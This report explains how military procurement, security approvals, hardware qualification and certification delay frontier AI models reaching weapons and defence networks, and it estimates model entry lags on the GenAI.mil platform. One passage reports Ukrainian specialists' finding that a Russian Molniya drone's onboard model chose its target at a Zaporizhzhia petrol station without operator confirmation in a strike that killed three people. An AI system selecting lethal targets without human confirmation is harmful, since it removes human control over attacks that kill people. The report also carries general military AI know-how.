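# How certification, hardware qualification and procurement delay frontier AI in weapons systems

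## What counts as a frontier model reaching a weapon, and how to time it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models, run them in data centres and release new ones every few months. Armed forces also want to use them, but officials must first buy the model, accept the security risk of running it and, if it goes into an aircraft or weapon, satisfy themselves that the whole system is safe. These steps take time, so the model is older when it enters military use.

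Weapons programmes move much more slowly than AI companies. Four models that led the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities came out in about seven months: OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, its o1 in December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April. Major US weapons programmes take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's auditors. The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since late 2025, set a target in its January AI strategy of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026).

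The twelve years are for a whole weapon and the 30 days for a piece of software, so the figures do not contradict each other. Which is the better guide depends on where the model is supposed to run, which depends first on what it needs in order to run.

### Memory, power and a data link

A model consists of numbers called parameters, and a computer has to keep all of them in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The leading American companies do not publish how many parameters their models have. The next best guide is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they are only a little behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail closed models by about four months. The French company Mistral released one with a trillion parameters in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).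 The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one with 1.6 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and estimates that its reasoning is three to six months behind the frontier. Most of its parameters are stored in four bits, or half a byte, each, so the model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes of memory before it processes any input.

The computer inside a drone is much smaller. NVIDIA, a chipmaker, sells Jetson Orin modules for robots and other small machines. They have between 4 and 64 gigabytes of memory and draw 7 to 75 watts. DeepSeek's model needs more than twelve times the memory of the largest module.

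The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one word fragment. This reduces the arithmetic but saves hardly any memory, because the next fragment may need different parameters. A drone's computer would also still be too slow. At half a byte each, 49 billion parameters take up about 25 gigabytes, which the computer has to read from memory for every fragment. The fastest Jetson Orin modules read about 205 gigabytes a second, so even with enough memory to hold the whole model, the drone would get about eight fragments a second.

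Data centres do not have this problem. NVIDIA's current rack for very large models holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs) with a combined 20.7 terabytes of memory. By the company's count, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of these GPUs, which works out at about 180 kilowatts per rack, as much as 2,400 of the highest-power Jetson modules. A large model can run on less than a rack. An earlier Mistral model with 675 billion parameters runs on a single server with eight GPUs, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI's page for the model. A server like that could fit in a ship or a command post, and perhaps in a large aircraft, but not in a missile.

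The alternative is to leave the model in the data centre and reach it by radio. This works well for a planner at a desk but badly at the front line, where both sides jam radio signals. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, largely because the drone no longer needs a steady link and constant piloting. The study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have products to sell, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is little doubt that autonomous navigation helps. A drone that relied on a distant model would again need the radio link that its makers are trying to eliminate.

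### Onboard models

Most AI inside weapons today is therefore an onboard model, which is much smaller than a frontier model and runs on the weapon's own computer. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets because such models run fast on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes.

Russia uses similar hardware. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), the civilian Jetson Orin is used in Molniya, V2U and Shahed drones and in the S-71M air-launched missile. The Molniya module that Ukrainian specialists examined was unencrypted, so they could see that it had been trained to recognise particular categories of object, including petrol station equipment. Such a model cannot write code or plan a campaign, but its task requires neither. The specialists say that in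 a strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, a Molniya chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks, without an operator's confirmation.

General-purpose language models also come in small sizes. The Mistral family that includes the 675-billion-parameter model also has versions with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and NVIDIA presents the family as suitable for anything from a data-centre rack to small devices. At four bits per parameter, the 14-billion version takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range Jetson. But Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming GPU only match the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The gap is presumably wider still for a drone, since a top gaming GPU draws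 several times the power of any Jetson Orin. A small general model is therefore something like a year behind the frontier on the day it is released, before any official review begins.

### Four places where AI can sit

Military AI is used in four kinds of place, and the time it takes to reach each varies so much that an estimate for one is nearly useless for another.

Office and planning networks are the easiest places to deploy a frontier model. Staff there use it to draft, search, summarise and write code. Memory and power hardly matter because the model runs in a data centre. The Department of War's platform for this is GenAI.mil. By the department's count, more than 1.6 million of its people used it in the first six months.

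Decision support is software that helps people plan, analyse or choose targets but does not steer or fire a weapon. The computing is much the same as in an office, but a mistake can lead to a strike on the wrong building. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) covers two cases from Ukraine, the army's partnership with the American software company Palantir and the Delta battle-management system. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is meant to supply AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. A frontier model can work in these first two places as it is. A model that recommends a target to an officer certainly plays a part in the use of weapons, though whether it has "reached a weapon" depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

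Mission autonomy is software that decides what an uncrewed vehicle does to carry out its task, as distinct from the software that keeps it flying. Auterion's *Skynode S* separates the two in hardware, with a flight controller and a mission computer on a single board. The mission computer has its own AI processor. According to the company's account in Janes, a defence publication, an operator marks a target through the drone's camera and the drone then flies itself into it, even where jamming has cut off satellite navigation and radio. Because the mission software runs on its own computer, engineers can in principle replace it without changing the code that keeps the drone in the air.

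Flight-critical, fire-control, nuclear and space systems make up the last and hardest group. A failure in flight-critical software can cause the loss of the aircraft, and fire-control software aims and releases weapons. These systems are grouped together because a failure may be catastrophic or, in a satellite, because nobody can go and repair it. The group sometimes overlaps with mission autonomy. On a one-way attack drone, for example, steering at the target and firing at it are the same act. It seems most sensible to count such a drone under mission autonomy, because its AI arrives on the mission-autonomy computer, though the reviews for a weapon may still apply.

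### The approvals and their order

Between a model's release and its use in any of these places stand several approvals. They usually come in roughly this order:

1. Procurement is the buying. Someone writes down what the military needs, finds the money and signs a contract. For a new weapon it takes in the development as well.
2. Authority to operate is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. The official does not thereby vouch for the model's answers.
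3. Qualification consists of tests showing that hardware survives the conditions of its use, such as heat, shock, vibration and radiation. It concerns the computer, whatever model the computer runs.
4. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets its safety requirements. An aircraft's flight-critical software is the standard case.
5. Weapon reviews settle whether a weapon is safe to handle, lawful to use and under enough human control. Some of this work may take place before development begins, and the rest before troops receive the weapon.

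Few products need all five steps. A chatbot on an office network often needs only procurement and an authority to operate. An armed drone may also need qualification and the weapon reviews, and anything flight-critical needs certification as well. The Department of War's strategy lists authorities to operate, testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate, so the department's leaders evidently believe these steps cause delays. The strategy does not estimate how much delay any of them causes.

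Adding up the time of every approval usually overstates the delay, because some approvals can run in parallel, and then only the longest of them counts. Suppose that a security approval takes 10 weeks, a legal review 6 and tests on the vehicle 12 (the numbers are invented). One after another, they take 28 weeks. If all three start on the same day, they take 12, and halving the legal review saves nothing. Most real programmes fall in between. If the tests cannot begin until the security approval is granted, but the legal review runs alongside, the total is 22 weeks (10 plus 12). Speeding up one approval therefore shortens the total only if something else was waiting for that approval. A failed test adds to the delay, because the product has to go back and every step that depends on the test has to wait.

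### Entry lag, refresh interval and average age

Entry lag is the time from a model's public release to its first operational use in a given military system. A signed contract or demonstration flight does not count as operational use. Refresh interval is the time between fielding one model or software version and fielding its replacement.

People often quote the entry lag alone, and it understates how old the AI in use is. Say that every model enters service L weeks after its release and that a replacement comes every R weeks, each with the same lag. On its first day in service the model is already L weeks old. It grows a week older every week until the replacement arrives, by which time its age is L + R. The new model then starts again at L. Plotted over time, the age climbs in a straight line, drops and climbs again, like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a straight line lies halfway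 between its ends, so

average age = (L + (L + R)) ÷ 2 = L + R ÷ 2,

or the entry lag plus half the refresh interval. With 8 weeks of lag and a replacement every 16 weeks, the model in use goes from 8 weeks old to 24, and its average age is 16 weeks.

Network engineers use the same sawtooth to measure how stale a stream of updates is when it arrives, and the survey *Age of Information* (2020) covers the general case, in which lags and intervals vary. Varying the intervals raises the average age. If replacements alternate between 4-week and 28-week intervals, the average interval is still 16 weeks, but with the same 8-week lag the average age rises to 20.5 weeks, because users spend most of their time in the long intervals.

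The formula also shows that a fast first delivery does not by itself keep models current. The Department of War does not want its people working with models that are "months or years old". An office that installed a new model once a year, each time 30 days after its release, would always meet the 30-day target, but the model in use would still be about seven months old on average. The formula also assumes that all lags are equal. When the first model arrives inside a new weapon after many years and later ones arrive as software updates within weeks, the formula holds for the updates, and the first lag should be reported separately.

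Timing the delay also requires choosing which model's release to count from, because a frontier model can help make the small model that runs on a weapon without running there itself. It can label drone footage, generate training scenes, write software for the onboard computer, or produce answers that the smaller model is trained to imitate, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to merge separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields into one model, though that model was itself very large.

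Suppose a company releases a frontier model in January. A drone maker uses it to label footage in February, retrains a target detector on the labels in March and delivers the detector to a unit in April. The frontier model may still lack permission to run on a planning network by then. Counted from the January release, the detector takes three months to reach the drone, while the frontier model never reaches it because it is too large to fit. The drone gains a better detector but not the frontier model's general ability to reason or plan. Someone who wants to know how accurately drones will find their targets next year should therefore time the detector. To find out when a weapon will carry frontier-level reasoning on board, one has to time the frontier model itself or wait until a small model catches up with it.

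## How long buying the weapon takes

The longest delay for an AI model meant to run inside a new weapon is usually the wait for the weapon itself. The United States buys large weapons in a fixed sequence of steps, and engineers finalize the onboard computer at an earlier step than the software.

### From a stated need to the first usable weapon

A military service begins with a requirement, a document describing what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must carry. The requirement seldom names a processor, but it largely determines the weapon's size and weight, and so how much electricity and cooling a computer inside it can have.

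The service then needs Congress to approve funding. It usually starts preparing a budget about two years before the fiscal year in which it can spend the money. If Congress is late and passes a stopgap budget, new programmes generally cannot start. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report on waste, GAO objects that the department has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands what a programme will involve. Officials also have a reason to commit money quickly, because another programme may otherwise get it.

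Companies then bid for the contract, and officials compare the bids and choose a winner. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to rule. By this stage each bidder has sketched a design that includes an onboard computer, and development starts from the winner's sketch.

Development is often the longest step. Engineers turn the sketch into detailed drawings, and the service judges at the critical design review whether the design is ready to build. Changing the computer after that is expensive, because a different one may draw more power, give off more heat and need new wiring, and the team would have to repeat some of its tests. Programmers can keep changing the software for much longer.

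Changes to the weapon have to stop, at least for a while, when testing begins, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Developmental tests compare the weapon with its specification, and operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. Production often starts before the tests are over. The US Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, although most developmental testing will run until April 2028. Late software is one of the reasons for the T-7's delays, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

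The last step is initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon in a minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. Factories may keep building it for decades afterwards, which gives the service chances to change the weapon's computer and software.

### What the twelve-year average measures

The best figures on the whole sequence come from GAO's July 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Of these, 75 are major programmes on the ordinary route, 23 are on a faster route called the middle tier, and six have not formally started. The auditors collected cost and schedule documents, sent a questionnaire to 72 programmes and interviewed officials, so much of what they know about how programmes work comes from the programme offices. The assessment leaves out classified programmes.

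GAO's average of just over 12 years is the total time from programme start to first capability. The previous year's assessment, which covered 106 programmes, put the average at almost 12 years. The headline of Peck's (2026) article on the newer assessment, *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule*, presents this total as a delay, but a programme that was planned to take 12 years and did so would be on schedule.

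The average also combines actual times with forecasts. The 43 major programmes that have reached first capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and are forecast to take an average of 149 months, or 12.4 years. The other 15 have no date or a classified one. The 60 programmes with dates average about 137 months, or 11.4 years. "Over 12 years" therefore describes the unfinished programmes better than the finished ones.

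Even the 12-year average is probably too low for the programmes now under way. It leaves out six that have yet to set a new date after long delays. Eight others have kept their final date while postponing the tests and production decisions that lead up to it, which GAO takes as a sign that the final date will slip too. The average also counts only from a programme's formal start, after much of the work on the requirement. Some programmes never deliver anything, and buying software can be slow too. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites that consisted mainly of software, before ending it in April 2026.

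However, this sample consists of submarines, aircraft carriers, nuclear missiles and other very expensive systems, so it is weak evidence about small drones. Ukraine, for example, buys those through its own, much shorter procedure.

### Faster routes

The middle tier of acquisition lets a service skip much of the ordinary sequence if it can build a prototype or field a weapon within five years. This route is easiest to justify when the technology already works. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of a jet already in production for export customers, reached full-rate production within five years of starting on this route.

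Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the middle tier with immature technologies. GAO rates readiness on a nine-level scale and generally counts anything below level 7 as immature. Level 7 roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic operating conditions, and some of these technologies were at level 3 or 4. An AI model that does well in a data centre would presumably also count as immature for use in a missile until someone had shown it working in one.

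Programmes then tend to run out of their five years and move to the ordinary route, where development continues. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the middle tier and will take 14 years in all to deliver a first capability. The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile is still inside its five years, but its managers told GAO that "there is effectively zero margin left" in the schedule, even after the Air Force cut the planned test flights from seven to five.

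The five years can start well after a program joins the middle tier. The Army put its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle on the middle tier in 2018 but first committed money to it in 2021, and the department counts from 2021. A forecast that uses "five years" therefore needs to account for which date the period runs from.

GAO recommended that programmes on fast routes start only with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

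The software acquisition pathway best suits a model that changes every few months. A programme writes a short requirement instead of fixing a long one at the outset, agrees with future users on how they will be involved, and delivers the software in pieces. The Defense Department's rules call for usable software within a year of the first spending on it, and for new capabilities at least once a year after that. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made the pathway the preferred route for all software in weapons.

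Few large weapons programmes use the software pathway so far. In GAO's chapter on software, 51 programmes reported a modern approach, in which programmers build, test and release software in short cycles, compared with 55 a year earlier, when the portfolio was slightly different. Only three of the 51 were on the software pathway, up from none. Two of them, a satellite ground system and a military GPS receiver, moved there after their five years on the middle tier expired. The third, the XM30, uses the pathway for additional capabilities while the vehicle stays on the middle tier. That arrangement looks promising for AI, because the software can have a separate schedule from the vehicle.

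Three is an undercount for the Pentagon as a whole, since GAO's assessment covers large weapons and leaves most pure software programmes to other reviews. The gap between 51 and three still matters because, GAO found, the process for setting requirements on the other routes generally makes no allowance for software that arrives in stages. A team that writes code in two-week cycles can then wait years for a vehicle to put it in. Fewer than half of the programmes using modern methods had a software factory, the shared set of tools for building and testing code that the Pentagon's science advisers recommended in 2018.

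A programme on any of these routes can use an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that falls outside most of the normal federal procurement rules. Officials and a company can therefore negotiate terms such as payment and rights to the technology more freely, which appeals to commercial AI companies because they are rarely set up for government accounting. If a prototype built under the agreement succeeds, the service can often move to production without a new competition. The Pentagon bought prototype work from OpenAI this way in June 2025 for $200 million. Signing such an agreement may be most of the procurement for a model on an office network. It also shortens the choice of a contractor for a weapon, but engineers still have to design and test the same aircraft or missile.

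### The reforms of 2025

The department's leaders agree that the ordinary sequence is too slow, and in the second half of 2025 they changed two parts of it.

The first change was to requirements. For 22 years a joint process called JCIDS had reviewed what the services wanted to buy. Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered its end in August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memorandum of 7 November, the services now approve most of their own requirements. For the few that still need joint approval by law, the Joint Staff has 15 days and one round of comments. The memorandum also sets up a reserve of money for urgent joint problems, starting with the 2027 budget. But officials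 hand out that money during the annual budget review, and the rest of the budget system is unchanged. A service with a new use for AI may therefore get its requirement approved much sooner and still wait for the money.

The second change, announced the same day, was to how the department manages programmes. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes new "portfolio acquisition executives", each responsible for a group of related programmes. They can accept lower performance in exchange for faster delivery and waive technical standards that the law does not require. The services have two years to move their major programmes under these executives. Competing prototypes are to replace the lengthy studies that compared alternatives on paper.

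Two less prominent provisions may matter more for AI. The department wants companies to compete for individual modules of a weapon, and it wants the connections between modules described in a form other companies can use. It also wants permanent test facilities where a modified system can be certified quickly. Both provisions would help a military service replace a computer or software without reopening the whole design. The accompanying strategy also considers a new route that would use commercial products to deliver a complete chain from sensor to weapon within 24 months.

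There is some evidence that the services are carrying out the reforms. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Army gave the new executives authority to release equipment to troops. There is no good evidence yet that weapons arrive sooner. GAO's average went up, but this is only weak evidence against the reforms, since its data come mostly from 2025 and the programmes in it began long before. A weapon started in early 2026 that took only five years would arrive in 2031, so the average is a poor measure of any early effect.

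GAO examined the services' own plans in a second report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026. The plans let more people advise the new portfolio managers, which GAO welcomed, but they did not fully adopt development in repeated short cycles or give the managers enough power to make trade-offs. GAO attributes this partly to hesitancy inside the services and partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, budgets and acquisition, which have long been separate processes. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, is also cautious, and AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) argues that the reforms will not last without sustained support and structural changes.

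Staff losses may cancel out some of the gain. Of 48 programmes that GAO examined closely, 37 reported staff cuts, and one lost 38 per cent of its core team in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. The cuts also affect testing, and GAO found that weapons are reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls as a result (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). If a weapon arrives a year earlier because fewer people tested it, the measured entry lag is shorter, but it is doubtful whether the troops have the capability any sooner.

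### Britain and China

Britain has much the same problem. Its army signed the main development contract for the Ajax armoured vehicle in 2010 and expected it in service in 2017, but didn't declare a first operational capability until November 2025. Within weeks it paused use of the vehicle because soldiers had fallen ill. The government's defence review of June 2025 set targets for the time to a signed contract of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. These targets cover only the first few steps of the sequence.

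China publishes nothing like GAO's assessment, so outsiders have to estimate its timelines from first flights, parades and official announcements. Its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011, and the defence ministry announced that it was in service in September 2017, less than seven years later. The American F-35A took nearly ten years from its first flight in 2006 to initial operational capability. This suggests that China was faster over this stage, but outsiders don't know exactly when the J-20 programme started, and one pair of aircraft is thin evidence about a whole procurement system. A US Air Force general said in 2022 that China acquires advanced weapons five to six times as fast as the United States, but this was a remark in a talk, not a measurement.

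### Does a 12-year programme mean 12-year-old AI?

GAO warns that weapons programmes build to requirements fixed years in advance and risk delivering systems that are already obsolete. Successful companies, by contrast, recheck their product plans at least every six months. Even so, a weapon that takes 12 years to arrive does not necessarily carry AI that is 12 years old.

The AI in a weapon often cannot date from the start of the weapon's programme. A programme that took 12 years to reach first capability in 2026 began in 2014, three years before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that weapon contains a language model, someone must have chosen the model well after the programme began.

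The age of each part of a weapon system depends on when that part was fixed. In an invented example, a programme starts in 2027 and delivers in 2039. Engineers choose a computer in 2032 that came out in 2031. Programmers freeze the software for the final tests in 2037, with a model released that year. On the first day of service, the requirement is 12 years old, the computer is eight and the model is two. If the unit can then install a new model every year, six months after its release, the average age of the model in use falls to one year, by the formula given earlier, and no longer depends on the length of the programme.

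So the inference fails when the service chooses the software late or replaces it after delivery. It does not apply to a planning tool on an office network, which needs no new weapon. It also fails for aircraft designed to take new mission software, as the Air Force intends with its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Older programmes can change too. The Pentagon completed the F-35's original development only in March 2024, over a decade late, and is already upgrading the aircraft.

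The F-35 also shows how upgrading a weapon's processor can cause delays. Its newer software needs a new central processor, and problems with that upgrade led the Pentagon to stop accepting new jets from July 2023 to July 2024. GAO reported in 2023 that the aircraft's electronics needed more cooling than the designers had planned for, so the engine, which supplies air to the cooling system, had to work beyond its design limits. GAO estimated that the extra maintenance would cost $38 billion over the life of the fleet. A new processor that needs more power and cooling may therefore also affect the engine.

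The 14-year programme to replace the B-52's engines also replaces the system that generates the bomber's electricity. The Air Force is not doing this for AI, and the engines are surely the larger part of the work, but the programme gives an idea of how long changing an aircraft's power supply can take.

An old computer can still run a new model, however, if the model is small enough. If a drone's computer has 8 gigabytes of memory, its owner can load any model that fits, even one released last month, and small models keep getting better. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model would nearly fill that memory. The early choice of computer therefore limits the size of the model for as long as that computer stays in the weapon.

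Modular designs could raise that limit. Of 42 major and middle-tier programmes that GAO examined, 29 expect to use replaceable modules with open connections in the way GAO recommends. The programme for the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile is one of them, and it aims to upgrade components throughout the missile's life. Its managers said their greatest difficulty was that the module standards changed when they were already verifying the design. A new computer that fits the slot still has to run on the power and cooling that the original design allowed for.

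## Getting a model approved for military networks

For a model on an office or planning network, the main hurdle is getting an authority to operate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June 2026 that this can take as long as two years, by which time an AI model would be out of date, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Yet in April 2026, Google's then-latest model reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, eight weeks after its commercial release. GenAI.mil already had its approval, which may explain the difference, since a newcomer without an approved platform has to go through the whole process.

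### What the official approves

Federal law makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for the security of its computer systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates this responsibility to the services and commands, which appoint senior leaders as authorizing officials. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary programme manager seeking an authority to operate for a commercial drone swarm that runs on AI.

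Each approval covers one system for one use, including the people who operate it and the procedures they follow. A second unit with a different mission currently needs its own approval for the same software. So no official approves a model such as ChatGPT for every military purpose.

The programme manager first has to find an official who has the authority to approve the system and the time to review it. No directory lists these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a different field, and a drone swarm that guards bases could fall under the official for aircraft or the one for security forces. At least one real programme faced a backlog of more than a year. If the swarm handles the most sensitive raw intelligence, it needs a separate approval from the intelligence agencies.

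The applicant then has to find out what the official wants. Each official has different forms and priorities, and some keep the forms on portals that outsiders cannot access. In Carroll's example, getting the passwords takes weeks or months.

The programme then chooses an impact level, the Pentagon's measure of how sensitive the data on a cloud service is. Levels 4 and 5 both cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 has stricter and more expensive requirements and applies to "national security systems", though what counts as one is partly a matter of opinion. Commanders tend to think their own systems qualify. Many programmes choose level 5 even for a development environment that may not need it, because moving up from level 4 halfway through is more disruptive than starting at level 5. Level 6 is for secret data, and officials also speak of a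 level 7, apparently for more highly classified networks.

The impact level determines which security controls apply. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting stored files or recording who logs in. The government's standards institute, NIST, publishes a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems need several hundred. NIST intends officials to pick the ones that suit the mission. Some do, and will approve a system once it has a small set of critical controls. Others want all the controls in place first, because they suspect that a programme will stop improving its security once the system is approved.

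The contractor puts the controls in place and uploads evidence, which an assessor checks. In Carroll's hypothetical example, the assessor has set aside a week or two but doesn't know how AI systems work, and asks for documents that make no sense for a model or that nobody could produce. The assessment takes a month. The documents then wait for an official who may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and who returns them months later because one is missing.

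An authority to operate lasts up to three years, and often only one. During that time the programme must report significant changes, which the official may want to review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. Users could have a new AI model version within days if the official treats it as a routine update, but if every version counts as a significant change, the model cannot be updated much more often than a review can be completed.

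### Which step takes the time

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for figures on how long approval takes and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. Based on reports from programme managers, contractors, assessors and officials' staff, Carroll concludes that a company seeking its first approval loses most time in the first half of the process, before it has put any controls in place. In this half, the company has to find the official, get access to the requirements, settle the impact level and choose the controls. Carroll describes the split into halves as notional.

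One survey supports the claim. A cybersecurity firm that carries out such assessments reviewed 20 of its projects and found that they took up to 36 months. More than half were delayed by waits for passwords or access to portals, and unclear or inaccessible requirements were cited as a factor in those that ran over a year. The sample is small and comes from a single firm, but the finding fits what the practitioners say.

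People also measure approval time from different starting points. A programme manager counts from the contract, an authorizing official from the day a complete package arrives, and a contractor from the day someone explains the requirements. Reports of an "ATO in a day" nearly always come from programmes that already know their official and have automated their evidence. These programmes have already finished the first half of the process, so they spend their time on the later steps.

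This makes it doubtful how much Stanley's own remedy will help newcomers. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents that write the compliance documents, which should speed up the later steps but will be less useful to a company that has spent eight months looking for an official. Carroll would rather have the Pentagon publish its list of officials and the controls each considers critical, a simple step that doesn't require AI.

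### Borrowing an approval

A programme can avoid much of the approval work by building on a platform that is already approved. The Air Force, Navy, Army and some companies, including Palantir, run such platforms with firewalls, user accounts and logging in place. Carroll found that software designed for one of these platforms can inherit more than 80 per cent of its controls. Similarly, once a supplier's service is running on GenAI.mil, a new version of its model does not have to repeat the whole approval process.

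The design of the underlying cloud also affects the delay. A cloud company can build separate data centres for government customers, or it can keep them on its ordinary cloud and use software to control where their data goes and who can reach it. If it builds separate data centres, it has to install each new model a second time, on hardware it may have less of. If it uses software controls, the model is already running on the same machines, and the remaining work is mostly checking that the controls still work, but a flaw in them could expose government data to the rest of the cloud. Top-secret networks can't use a partitioned public cloud because they have no connection to the public internet.

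Google uses the software approach for GenAI.mil. Karen Dahut, who runs its public-sector business, says this lets Google get its software accredited faster than its competitors, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Dahut has a commercial interest in promoting Google's cloud. The comparison is also confounded because Google was the first supplier on the platform, which made approval easier for its later models whatever approach it used.

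The other shortcut is reciprocity, where one official accepts another's assessment instead of ordering a new one, but it works badly. Officials often don't know that an assessment exists, because each office restricts access to its files. Any they do obtain may be in an unfamiliar format and cover controls they care less about. They also have little reason to accept one, since they would share the blame for a breach and get no credit for the time saved. In Carroll's example, an Army official rejects the Air Force's approval of the same swarm for much the same job, and the programme manager puts together a new package. The Pentagon's 2024 guidance lets programmes appeal to the chief information officer, but appeals also take time.

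Carroll proposes to reverse the default, so that approval from any authorizing official would let every service field the system, except for an explicit list of high-risk systems such as nuclear command networks. This would avoid much repetition, but a mistake by the most lenient official would spread to every service, and programmes already shop around for lenient officials. The proposal therefore depends on the published minimum controls that Carroll wants alongside it.

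### The 30-day target

Secretary of War Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 orders the chief digital and AI officer, under the heading "AI Model Parity", to agree a schedule with AI companies "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and to make such deployment a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum also calls for quick reciprocity between authorizing officials and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

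The order does not define which models count as the latest, or say whether a model on one unclassified platform counts as deployed. Elsewhere, the memorandum promises leading models to all three million personnel "at all classification levels". The target would be much harder to meet if deployment required that.

The delay is easiest to check on GenAI.mil, which opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, at impact level 5. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that the company would join. In June, an OpenAI official still expected to be ready in early July, but ChatGPT Mil, the military version, opened on 31 August, 29 weeks after the announcement.

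Security took up much of that time, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds an environment for the model, separate from the commercial one, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A former official who took part in such tests called the preparation "arduous". It includes finding enough computing power and tracking which users may see what.

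When ChatGPT Mil opened, it ran GPT-5.4 Terra, which was no longer OpenAI's latest model. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. Thirty days from then would have been 8 August. OpenAI had already postponed the release from June while US officials reviewed the model's cybersecurity risks. The entry lag excludes that wait because it came before the public release.

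GPT-5.4's entry lag is harder to determine, but it was at least two months. Federal users could access the model through Amazon's cloud in June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, so it must have been public by then.

Approval seems to have been slower in 2024. Microsoft announced in May of that year that it had GPT-4 running on an isolated cloud for top-secret work, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model, but the intelligence agencies had not yet accredited it.

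| Model | Network | Public release | Available to users | Entry lag | Within 30 days? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | March 2023 | Running in May 2024, not yet accredited | More than about 14 months | Predates the target | Microsoft |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenAI.mil, level 5 | February 2026 | April 2026 | 8 weeks | No, unless a preview counts | Nextgov |
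| GPT-5.4 Terra | GenAI.mil, level 5 | By June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | At least 2 months | No | DefenseScoop, Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GenAI.mil, level 5 | 9 July 2026 (planned) | Not yet on 31 August 2026 | More than 53 days | No | DefenseScoop, Holmberg |
| Grok (version not named) | GenAI.mil, level 5 | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | DefenseScoop |

None of the models with known dates met the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest. Its users had a preview for several weeks before the full version arrived, and counting that preview as deployment would put the lag at around a month. The Pentagon signed an agreement for Grok at about the time GenAI.mil opened. Grok took more than eight months to appear, but without a version number there is no way to tell how old the model was.

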